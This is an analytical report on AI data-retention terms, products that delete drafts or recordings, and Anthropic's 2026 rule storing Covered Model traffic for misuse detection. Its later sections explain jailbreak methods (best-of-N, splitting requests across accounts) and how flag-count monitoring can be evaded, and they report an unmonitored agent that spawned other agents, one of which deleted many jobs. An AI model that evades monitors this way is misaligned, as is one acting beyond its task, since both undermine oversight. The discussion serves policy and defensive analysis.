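*API and data retention* also states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default unless the customer uses a Covered Model. This is hard to reconcile with a standard 30-day deletion period, unless Anthropic usually deletes content much sooner than it has to. A customer that needs certainty should ask for the contract wording. Anthropic has since renamed its older arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from a new one for customers of its strongest models.

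At Microsoft, even customers on standard terms leave fewer records than at OpenAI, because Microsoft stores only a sample of suspicious content. Customers with modified abuse monitoring avoid even this storage, but if automated checks find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask them to accept human review again. Small companies have little chance of getting this setting, because Microsoft offers it only to customers managed by one of its account teams or in an eligible programme. Microsoft may also apply stricter criteria to some advanced models.

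Once Microsoft has turned off storage for abuse monitoring, customers can see a property called "ContentLogging" set to "false" in their account. This confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, but it doesn't let customers inspect Microsoft's storage, and it doesn't cover other features that save data. Customers who want no storage at all should avoid file uploads, vector stores and the Responses API, according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum.

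Google's logging rules depend on the customer's contract. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, Google may log suspicious prompts from customers on its online terms, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. If the exempt customers are mostly large companies, as seems likely, Google's reviewers have the fewest records from the customers who send the most traffic.

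According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a customer that wants zero retention also has to change several settings and give up some features. The customer must stop one API from storing conversations, which it does by default, and turn off caches that last up to 24 hours. It must avoid answers based on Google Search, which leave queries in Google's logs for up to three days, and answers based on Google Maps, which leave prompts and outputs there for 30 days. Google's Deep Research agent keeps session data for seven days. Customers can't turn this off, but they can delete a session early.

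For a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Google Cloud still describes these logs as meeting "ZDR standards" for customers with a Master Agreement, because the logs stay in the customer's environment and no human at Google may review them. At OpenAI, ZDR means that the provider makes no such log, so two offers with the same name can differ by up to 30 days of stored text.

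Amazon's terms now vary by model. As late as April 2026, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* said that Bedrock didn't store customers' inputs and outputs. That is still true of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS retains nothing regardless of the customer's settings. But AWS now keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and customers who want an exemption have to ask their account team. AWS and the model's provider decide these requests together, separately for each account and model.

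The records kept when a company uses an OpenAI model can therefore differ depending on who sells access to it. OpenAI logs all content by default, while Microsoft and Amazon keep only material that looks suspicious. Google logs every prompt and response for 30 days for OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models, though projects with an approved ZDR exemption can avoid this. A company that OpenAI has refused ZDR could sharply reduce the records kept of its use by buying the model from Microsoft or Amazon.

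### A law firm's research tool

Suppose a law firm subscribes to a research tool that a small vendor built on an OpenAI model. A partner asks the tool whether a client, a listed manufacturer, must notify competition authorities before buying a rival. The question names both companies, and anyone who saw it could profit by trading in their shares. The vendor has told the firm that the tool "runs on zero data retention".

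In this invented case, the question first reaches the vendor's server, which saves it in a list of recent searches so the partner can find it again. The server then sends it to OpenAI through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to different providers. To look up precedents, the model sends search terms, including both companies' names, to an outside case-law database. The copies are as follows.

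| Who handles the question | Terms | Longest-lived copy outside the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Keeps recent searches | 12 months |
| Gateway | ZDR | None |
| OpenAI | ZDR | Cache, up to 24 hours |
| Case-law database | Logs queries | 90 days |

OpenAI has kept its promise, yet the two names remain on an outside server for a year. In general, if the companies in a chain keep their copies for *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ days, the client's secret stays exposed for

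*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

If the vendor deleted its search list, *T* would fall only to 90 days, because the database would still have the names. *T* falls to one day only if both the vendor and the database stop storing the question. Even a careful firm may fail to check all four outside companies. If it is 95% sure of each one, and its mistakes about them are independent, it is only about 81% sure of the whole chain (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

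The chain can also change after the firm has checked it. Suppose the vendor moves to Claude, obtains ZDR from Anthropic, and adds a feature that reviews hundreds of contracts overnight. If its engineers use Anthropic's batch service, Anthropic stores the material for 29 days. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use features that ZDR doesn't cover, and describes using one as "a choice to step outside your ZDR arrangement" for the data concerned. In this case, the vendor's engineers made that choice without the firm or its client knowing.

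Anthropic could prevent such accidents, as it already does for customers who have set up their accounts for American health data. For them, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature and returns an error. Similarly, if a customer has chosen zero retention, AWS blocks requests to models that require retention, and the customer's administrators can stop anyone in their company from loosening the setting. A blocked request is inconvenient, but it alerts the vendor to the problem before any text is stored.

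A vendor's ordinary work can also put data outside ZDR. Anthropic grants ZDR to one organisation at a time, so a vendor that opens a second account for a new product has to apply again. ZDR also doesn't cover the copy created when one of the vendor's staff pastes the partner's question into Anthropic's web console to investigate a bad answer.

The firm can protect itself by asking the vendor which companies receive any part of a question, how long each keeps it, and which features are in use. It should also ask for notice before any of this changes. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that, for Covered Models, Anthropic allows certain products to extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers. The terms are between Anthropic and the vendor, though, and the firm would still have to ask about the database.

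The vendor's list of searches can be a liability, but it might also help an investigator establish what the partner had asked if the tool invented a precedent and the client lost money by relying on it. A firm that saves the question and answer in its own client file wouldn't need the vendor's copy.

### How many customers use ZDR?

The five companies' retention documents don't give the share of their traffic that runs under ZDR. The nearest figure comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. By May 2025, the company had reported that half of its users had turned on its privacy mode (Willison, 2025). Cursor said that in this mode it took care not to store raw code on its servers beyond a single request.

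Half of Cursor's users don't necessarily produce half of its traffic, and programmers may guard their code more closely than other people guard their prompts. These users also didn't all necessarily decide against storage. Cursor explains in *Privacy and data* that privacy mode is now on by default for teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off. The company describes the mode mainly as a guarantee that nobody will train models on the user's code, which doesn't promise that the code will be deleted. Even in privacy mode, Cursor stored embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of code) and disguised file names. Willison pointed to research showing that attackers can sometimes recover the original text from embeddings.

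ZDR is also becoming easier to buy. Vercel, which runs a gateway to many providers' models, offers it for single requests or whole teams to customers with a paid account. A hobbyist who buys credits can turn it on for a request, whereas OpenAI sends applicants to its sales team. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* called OpenAI's August announcement a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic. Such competition suggests that more than a few customers care about retention terms, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

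Even an exact count of traffic under reduced logging would overstate the demand for fewer records, because it would include companies that wanted storage in Japan, programmers whose employer's default was privacy mode, and Google customers whose contract happened to exempt them.

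## Which AI products are designed to leave little behind?

A company with a zero-retention contract can still keep its own copy of every question and answer. Some products remove that option by discarding a draft, transcript or recording as part of their normal operation. The deployer then has the finished document but not the material needed to check it.

### How Draft One writes a police report

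Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police departments, sells Draft One, which drafts officers' reports. The officer selects a recording, the software transcribes the audio, and a large language model turns the transcript into a first-person account. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-4. Draft One doesn't process the video, so it leaves bracketed gaps where the officer should add what the audio lacks. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it matches their memory, and either submits it in Axon's records system or pastes it into another company's.

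In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One saved neither its first draft nor the officer's later versions. If the officer pasted the text into another company's records system, the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. No record would show which sentences in the final report came from the officer and which came from the model.

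Axon's senior product manager for generative AI told police customers at a recorded roundtable that the company didn't store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for departments and attorneys' offices. In a criminal case, prosecutors could have to find a saved draft and give it to the defence. Another Axon employee argued that an officer who types a report in a word processor doesn't have to save every version either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, combines the work of an officer and a company's software.

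Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a different reason for keeping drafts in the browser: to prevent reports from being stored outside the department's records system. Police reports name victims and witnesses, so stray copies are a risk. But Axon already stores the body-camera recording and transcript, which contain most of the same personal details, so discarding the draft adds little privacy for the people in it.

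### When an officer's account is disputed

The ACLU points out that police reports are often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors and judges rely on them long before anyone testifies. Suppose an officer asks a man outside a shop whether he took a jacket. The man says "yeah" while the officer is still talking, and the report states that he admitted the theft. At trial, the officer testifies that the man never confessed.

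The jury could hear the "yeah" on the recording, but not learn from it how the word became a confession in the report. If the first draft contained the confession, the model probably misread the exchange and the officer failed to correct it. If the draft left it out, the officer added it and has contradicted their own words under oath. Without the draft, a dishonest officer could blame the software, as EFF warned in December 2025, and an honest officer would have trouble proving that the mistake came from the software.

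Without the drafts, no one can measure how often such mistakes reach the final report, either. The Berkeley Criminal Law and Justice Center's *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025) distinguishes hallucinations, such as speech that never occurred, from attribution errors, such as an officer's command assigned to the suspect. It treats the rate at which officers catch either kind as unknown. A researcher could estimate that rate by comparing a few hundred recordings with the matching first drafts and final reports if the drafts were kept.

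Axon's safeguards address whether officers read the draft. By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or incidents that led to an arrest, though a department can lift both limits. A department can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, that the officer must remove before submitting the report. Another setting requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. At 10%, the officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Text that fills the bracketed gaps counts towards the 40, so an officer could meet the requirement by describing the shop, without correcting the false confession.

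### What Axon could see and the police could not

Draft One kept an audit log of events, such as an officer requesting a draft and signing the statement, but the log didn't record text. EFF found no way for a department to export a list of all its AI-written reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't search for those reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could, because it required a disclosure in every one. A search for the words "draft one" returned more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025.

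The police department in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty in August 2024, when a reporter asked for its AI-written reports. An Axon representative first explained how to look through individual officers' logs, then wrote that Axon tracked these reports internally and had exported the data. Axon could therefore identify the department's AI-written reports when the department couldn't.

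Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated the month before EFF's investigation appeared, describes software that compares the draft with the submitted report, removes personal details and summarises the changes. A later feature, according to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, learns a department's preferred style from its drafts and finished reports. Comparing the two versions was therefore feasible, and useful enough for Axon to do it for its own purposes, while a defence lawyer had no draft to compare with the report. These uses don't show that Axon secretly kept whole drafts.

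Axon has since given departments a better view of how officers use Draft One. Its 2026 guide describes a report that covers all of a department's officers. The log also records when the software blocked a request because of the incident type and the officer then changed the type to get a draft.

### California's SB 524

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored it, and the state's police chiefs' association and a large police union group opposed it, according to KQED's *New State Law Requires Additional Safeguards When Police Use Generative AI*.

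The resulting law is *California Penal Code section 13663*. A police report written fully or partly with AI must disclose this and name every program used, and the officer must sign to verify the facts. For as long as the agency keeps the official report, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report. The vendor may use the agency's data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, though it may access the data to fix faults and improve accuracy.

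An earlier version of the bill would have required agencies to keep every draft. Legislators narrowed it after the police union group objected to the work and "broad liability" this would create. The compromise still preserves most of what a court needs, because comparing the first draft with the final report shows the total effect of the edits, though not their order or whether a supervisor asked for them.

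The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement. In the jacket case, this would make it harder for the defence to treat the model's false confession as something the officer said. The lawyer could still use the draft to argue that the officer approved a report without checking it. The section gives the defence no separate right to see the draft, so access depends on the ordinary disclosure rules. The section also sets no penalty for an agency that loses a draft.

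When the governor signed the bill, EFF saw three ways to comply: Axon could change the product, officers could save drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. Axon changed the product, planning a setting for December 2025 that keeps the original draft. The setting is offered only in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this default avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its retention rules. A California department that left the setting off would break the law with its first AI-written report unless it saved the draft some other way.

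The deletion settings can also remove drafts too early. A department can have Axon delete each draft along with the recordings behind it. If the department keeps recordings for two years and reports for ten, the drafts will disappear eight years before the reports. Axon advises such departments to leave automatic deletion off. In Axon's records system, a department also loses the whole draft if it redacts the narrative when partly sealing an incident. Axon tells departments that want to keep these drafts to download them first.

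Even a saved draft may not show who introduced a false statement. Before the model writes the draft, the officer can dictate or type extra details for it to include. Axon doesn't store this input, although the log shows whether the officer supplied any. The table applies to statements in the final report that neither the recording nor the report's other fields support.

| Is it in the first draft? | Did the officer supply extra details? | Where it probably came from |
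|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | The officer, while editing |
| Yes | No | The model |
| Yes | Yes | The model or the officer's details; the log can't settle it |

If an officer typed "he admitted it" into the details box, the first draft could therefore make the mistake look like the software's. The law defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence" and doesn't expressly require agencies to keep what the officer typed. Its definition of AI mentions systems that work from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but not from typed notes. Draft One can write a narrative from typed details alone if the department allows it, and a court might have to decide whether the law covers such a report.

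### What the police have done since

Fresno's police department, an early user, told KQED in October 2025 that it was working with its vendor on storing first drafts and didn't expect the law to be especially burdensome. This weakens the argument that keeping first drafts is impractical.

Other agencies have refused to use AI for reports, though not always because of missing drafts. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued on 31 December, cited SB 524 and authorised no generative AI for reports. The department's later order, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), extended this to search warrants and other official documents, and warned that uploads could expose victims and case details. San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* bars AI from any document that an officer must attest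 to under penalty of perjury, but lets the chief suspend the rule for report-writing pilots. In Washington state, the King County prosecutor's office refuses narratives written with AI.

The law's retention duty hasn't stopped San Diego's large police department from considering AI report-writing tools. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the department asked companies for information about such tools and estimated a contract at between $500,000 and $3 million. The police chief thinks the tools could speed up report writing, while the officers' union wants the city to fund staffing first, according to *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training* (Aarons, 2026).

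Utah passed a weaker law in 2025. It requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification that the report is accurate, but EFF's comparison of the two laws lists a duty to keep the first draft only for California's. A Utah defence lawyer may therefore learn that AI helped write a report but be unable to find out which parts it wrote.

### Meetings without a transcript

Microsoft Teams, a program for video meetings, lets people use its Copilot assistant without saving a transcript. Copilot temporarily converts speech to text so that participants can ask what they missed or what the group decided, and Microsoft discards that text when the meeting ends. Among the participants, only the organiser can choose this mode, though a company's administrators can require a saved transcript instead.

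Suppose a project team agrees to deliver a bridge inspection by 15 March. Copilot gives a latecomer the date as 5 March, and she puts that in an email to the client. If the client later complains about a missed deadline, nobody can establish whether Copilot transcribed the date wrongly, summarised it wrongly, or gave the right date and she mistyped it. A saved transcript might show a mistake in the summary, but reliably checking the transcript itself would require a recording.

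Before AI assistants, most meetings left no transcript, and companies relied on someone's notes. Deleting the transcript restores that situation, except that an AI may have written the notes and can't be questioned later about what was said. Participants can disagree, admit mistakes or mention a colleague's illness more freely when they aren't creating a searchable file for their manager. The company also avoids a word-for-word record that an opponent could demand in discovery.

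This mode suits a brainstorming session better than a meeting where a company dismisses an employee or approves a loan. In those meetings, the company could keep short minutes and have the participants confirm them the same day, while they still remember what they agreed. That would record the decision without storing the whole conversation.

### Medical scribes that delete the audio

A medical scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose scribe had more than 30,000 clinician users, erased the original audio, citing "data safety reasons". The report didn't attribute the policy to requests from patients. A former OpenAI engineer told the AP that nobody can catch errors once the recording is gone.

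Nabla's scribe used a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran thousands of short recordings through Whisper and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. Nearly two-fifths of these invented passages were potentially harmful, for example because they introduced violence or a false relationship between people. The recordings came from research interviews, many with people who have aphasia, a language disorder, so the rate doesn't apply to consultations. Speech recognition has also improved since then.

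A scribe can also make mistakes when it turns an accurate transcript into a note. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation*, Tierney and colleagues (2024) studied scribes at a large Californian medical group. They found the notes generally good, but in one case the doctor had talked about scheduling a prostate examination and the note recorded it as done.

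The doctor could catch that error the same afternoon, but another doctor who read the note two years later would have no reason to doubt it and might not order an examination the patient needed. If the patient then sued, the main evidence would probably be his memory and a signed medical record that disagreed with it. Deleting the audio protects the hospital here, because no recording can contradict the note. It can also hurt a doctor who explained a risk that the scribe left out of the note.

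But deleting recordings protects patients' privacy more than Draft One's deletions protect suspects' privacy. A recording contains the patient's voice and everything they mentioned during the visit, perhaps a daughter's addiction or a violent husband, much of which a careful doctor would leave out of the chart. Often no other copy of those remarks exists. A hospital could avoid accumulating years of recordings by keeping the audio for only a few weeks after the doctor signs the note. Patients who read the note online would still have time to object.

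### Services that promise no logs

Some companies sell access to AI models with a promise not to log prompts or answers. Venice, a chatbot service launched in 2024, tells users that it stores their conversation history in their own browsers rather than on its servers. Users ask for this lack of records by choosing the service. A user who clears the browser may destroy the only copy, and then couldn't prove, for example, that the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine.

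A customer can't verify a no-log promise by using the service, because a server that stores a prompt returns the same answer as one that doesn't. The customer could plant a unique phrase in a prompt and watch for it to appear elsewhere, which would be strong evidence that somebody had kept it. But the prompt could still have been stored even if the phrase never appeared. An outside auditor can inspect the company's settings and code, though the company could change them after the auditor leaves.

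Apple tried to make its promise checkable in Private Cloud Compute, a system it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software its servers run and lists each version in a public, tamper-evident log. The phone checks cryptographic proof of which version a server is running and sends the request only if that version is listed. Apple also left out general-purpose logging tools, so only predefined technical data can leave the server.

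Researchers can therefore look for hidden logging in the published software instead of relying on Apple's policy alone. They still have to trust that Apple's chips correctly report which software is running and that nobody has tampered with the machines, and they may overlook a flaw in the code. The design also makes secret changes harder. If a court ordered an ordinary provider to start saving chats, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025, the provider might comply by changing settings in a way users couldn't detect. Apple would have to list new software where outsiders could notice it.

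As with zero data retention, a deployer that reaches a no-log service through its own software can still keep its own copy.

### Whom the deletion protects

Deletion protects the person recorded only if it removes something that the operator doesn't also hold in another form.

| Product | What remains | Gain for the person recorded | Gain for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft One without saved drafts | Body-camera recording and final report | Very little | Fewer documents to disclose |
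| Teams without a saved transcript | Notes and copied summaries | More freedom to speak | No full transcript for an opponent to demand |
| Medical scribe that deletes audio | Signed note | Private remarks disappear | Less to lose in a breach; no recording to contradict the note |
| No-log inference | Any copy the customer keeps | Fewer outsiders can read the prompt | The provider has no text to hand over |

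By this test, Draft One's deletion mainly protects the operator. The debate over SB 524 also suggests this, since public defenders, who represent many of the people recorded, wanted the drafts kept, while police groups resisted. Meeting assistants and medical scribes protect both sides, although a patient may usually want the recording destroyed but want it kept after a misdiagnosis. No-log inference protects a private user, who is both the customer and the person whose words would be logged. When a bank uses it to assess loans, the applicants gain some privacy from the model provider, but whether they can challenge a refusal depends on what the bank chose to save.

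## What happened when Anthropic required records for its strongest models?

Venice and Apple offer keeping no records as a feature. In June 2026, Anthropic instead required 30 days of storage for use of its strongest models, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Within three months, it had offered some of those customers an exemption.

### The rule of 9 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, went on general sale. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its label for models capable enough to need special treatment. The main consequence, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, was that every prompt and output would be stored for 30 days, on Anthropic's own platform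 and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored the conversations of consumers and of businesses on standard terms. The rule affected organisations with ZDR, and Forrester told its clients that the rule overrode their existing agreements. These organisations could limit the effect by turning on retention only in the workspaces (separate areas of an account) where they wanted to use Fable. A law firm might use Fable in one workspace to study published judgments and keep its clients' contracts in another, where ZDR still applied but only older models were available. On Microsoft's Foundry, the firm would have needed a separate cloud subscription.

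By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data. Anthropic promised to use the conversations only for safety and to delete them after 30 days, unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. According to *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026), the two-year limit for flagged material applies here too.

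At launch, Anthropic had promised deletion "in almost all cases". A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, read this as permission to keep data for as long as Anthropic liked. The two-year limit partly addresses that complaint. The commenter also pointed out that "all traffic" from a coding agent can include a company's entire codebase, and the access controls don't remove this problem. An agent has to read the files it works on, so a month of its traffic may amount to a copy of the customer's product.

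### Why Anthropic wanted the records

A filter that checks each request separately can't detect repeated attempts at the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. If a filter stops 99% of the variations, an attacker who tries 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

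An attacker can also divide a harmful project into requests that look ordinary. In an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters and Axios quoted, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network administrator could have good reasons for either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that a provider needs to see some activity over time, but they disagreed about whether it had to keep the text itself.

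Anthropic's other main reason was credential theft. It reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some misuse involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, and that it found this misuse difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Checking customers carefully before granting ZDR doesn't solve this, because a thief who obtains a trustworthy bank's API key (the password its software uses to reach the model) looks like the bank to the provider.

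Misuse of a customer's account may also harm the customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the 186-page report, describes Anthropic's concern that someone with a compromised key could attack the customer's own systems, data and employees. A bank that refuses storage to protect its clients may therefore make it harder to notice a thief using its account against them.

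### Did stored text catch the attackers?

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote in the risk report that it had seen attacks through compromised accounts and keys, and had caught several only by looking across many requests over time. This is the most direct evidence for the rule. But "several" doesn't establish how often such attacks are caught, and looking across requests doesn't necessarily mean reading them. For example, a burst of activity at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar country might reveal a stolen key without the text of any request.

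Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one group of cases, criminals suspected of links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole AI keys from a target's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. A suspected Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI at every stage. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites another case from the report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, one agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

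All of these attackers worked over many requests, and Anthropic could hardly have described their methods in such detail without stored text. However, the cases don't show that the June rule helped Anthropic catch anyone. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover, so Anthropic was able to investigate them under its older retention terms. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and its only misuse case involving those models was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Other attackers may have used ZDR accounts and escaped notice, but the published cases can't show how many.

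Keeping records also does less to prevent fast attacks. One attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Unless software examines the traffic within that time, a 30-day record mainly helps investigators identify other victims and block the attacker's next campaign.

Anthropic clearly needed stored text in a case involving its own contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the outside workers who rate Claude's answers ran without the filters that block dangerous biology. The traffic included about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters had also stopped their results from being recorded, so Anthropic had to check for misuse by running a newer classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised security tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic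 found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its monitoring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company then cut off their access within 90 minutes.

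Records help only if a person or a program examines them. The monitor that reads both prompts and answers sampled just 0.2% of one category of Anthropic's internal traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all occurred in that category. If an agent made 100 calls during such an incident and the monitor picked calls at random, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of sampling at least one of them.

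Anthropic has also had to investigate an incident without records. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it can't confirm this.

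### Counting flags

A simple calculation shows what a provider gains by looking at many requests. Suppose a classifier mistakenly flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and flags only 5% of an attacker's, because most of what the attacker sends resembles normal programming. Over 200 requests, an ordinary user gets two flags on average, and 86% of ordinary users get at least one, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack.

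The provider could instead wait until an account has seven flags. If flags occur independently of each other, the number on an account, *N*, roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events occur. For an account that gets *λ* flags on average, the chance of seven or more is

P(*N* ≥ 7) = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, 6.

For an attacker, *λ* is 200 × 0.05 = 10, and the chance is about 87%. For an ordinary user, *λ* is 2, and the chance is about 0.45%.

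Attackers are rare. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, then even at that accuracy the provider flags about 45 innocent accounts for each attacker. Only about 2% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, so a provider that automatically suspended all of them would nearly always punish an innocent customer.

The provider can reduce the false alarms by demanding more flags or by looking at a longer history.

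| Flag an account after | Attackers caught | Innocent accounts flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flag in 200 requests | Nearly all | About 8,600 |
| 7 flags in 200 requests | 87% | 45 |
| 10 flags in 200 requests | 54% | 0.5 |
| 14 flags in 400 requests | 93% | 0.8 |

Raising the threshold to ten almost eliminates false alarms but misses nearly half of the attackers. Doubling the history to 400 requests and raising the threshold to 14 catches more attackers than the original rule, and flags fewer than one innocent account for each attacker caught. The number of requests matters here, not the number of days. A coding agent might send 400 requests in an afternoon, while someone who asks a few questions a week would take years, so a 30-day window that is more than long enough for the agent is far too short for the occasional user.

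### Would scores without text be enough?

None of these rules requires the text of a prompt, so a customer could argue that Anthropic should store a few-byte score for each request and discard what the person wrote. Anthropic's ordinary ZDR terms already let it keep classifier results and flagged text, so the June rule mainly added the text of requests that no classifier had flagged.

Classifier scores would often be enough to catch a clumsy attacker. Someone who sends 300 variations of a forbidden prompt probably triggers the classifier repeatedly, and a provider can count those flags without reading anything. Telemetry, such as request times and volumes, may also expose a stolen key.

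But some users don't resemble the ordinary user in the calculation. Companies hire security testers to attack their own systems, and a classifier might flag these testers as often as it flags criminals. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 accounts belong to testers. The rule of 14 flags in 400 requests would then flag about 47 of them along with the attacker, and a longer history wouldn't help, because the testers' true flag rate is 5%. To tell them apart from the attacker, somebody has to look at what they were doing or know who they are. Anthropic said at launch that the stored data would help it identify and reduce false positives.

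The flagged requests alone might be enough to clear many testers. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity security firm SecureAuth, also suggested to Willing that providers should know much more about each customer. A provider that had verified a testing company in advance could treat its flags differently, but a thief who stole that company's key would get the same treatment.

Counting flags almost never catches attackers whose individual requests all look innocent. If the classifier flags 1% of their requests, the same rate as for everyone else, the rule of seven flags catches 0.45% of such attackers. Houze's example is one of these attacks, and to detect it the provider would need software that reads both questions together. Such attacks are the best argument for keeping unflagged text, at least until that software has examined it.

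An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. Two hundred requests divided among ten accounts produce about one flag per account, and the chance that any account reaches seven flags is below 0.1%. The provider would have to work out that the accounts belong together. Shared payment details or network addresses might reveal this without any text, but a careful attacker would vary both. Similarities between the prompts might then be the only clue.

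Keeping the text also lets the provider correct its own mistakes. A score records only what an earlier classifier concluded, and the provider can't run a better classifier on text it didn't keep. If the provider had stored only scores, it would have had no record of the contractors' 133 million exchanges.

The objection therefore succeeds against part of Anthropic's case. Scores and telemetry could detect many persistent attackers, but probably not the careful ones who worry Anthropic most. Even for those, Anthropic's argument shows only that the text must exist for a while and that software must be able to read it, not that Anthropic has to hold it.

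No one appears to have published a measurement of how much misuse a provider misses under ZDR. Anthropic could estimate it by taking attacks it has already confirmed in stored traffic and testing how many it would have caught with single-request checks alone, then with scores and telemetry, and finally with the full text. The estimate would leave out attacks nobody has discovered, but customers could still learn roughly how much refusing to share text reduces safety, which they now have to take on trust.

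### How customers and OpenAI reacted

Microsoft reportedly told employees almost immediately that its lawyers were evaluating the retention terms, which effectively restricted internal use of Fable 5, although Microsoft's own Foundry service offers the model to other companies. The reported concern was that customer data and confidential information would pass through the model. Also in June, the ARC Prize Foundation refused to test the model, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts.

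On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models for an unrelated reason. The US government had ordered it to restrict access by people who aren't US nationals. Mattson told Willing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down, because it didn't know who was using them. Access resumed on 1 July.

Willing reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models because the retention requirement conflicted with their privacy obligations. Anthropic describes the problem more mildly, saying that many customers, especially in regulated industries, "found it difficult" to use models with retention, though they generally understood its value for security. Neither account includes the number of businesses that turned the models down.

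In the risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic described the rule as unpopular but essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It also warned of "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

Five days later, OpenAI publicly committed to offering ZDR with its most advanced models. It was preparing to launch Astra, which it classed as having "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, so the commitment covered the kind of model for which Anthropic had required records. OpenAI was still testing Private Safety Processing, the monitoring system meant to make ZDR safe for such models, with early customers. The day before the commitment, OpenAI had said that it was pausing some training of new models because of safety concerns.

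On 20 August, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprises hold the required data in their own cloud storage. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) warned buyers that this would change who held the mandatory copy, but that a copy would still be kept.

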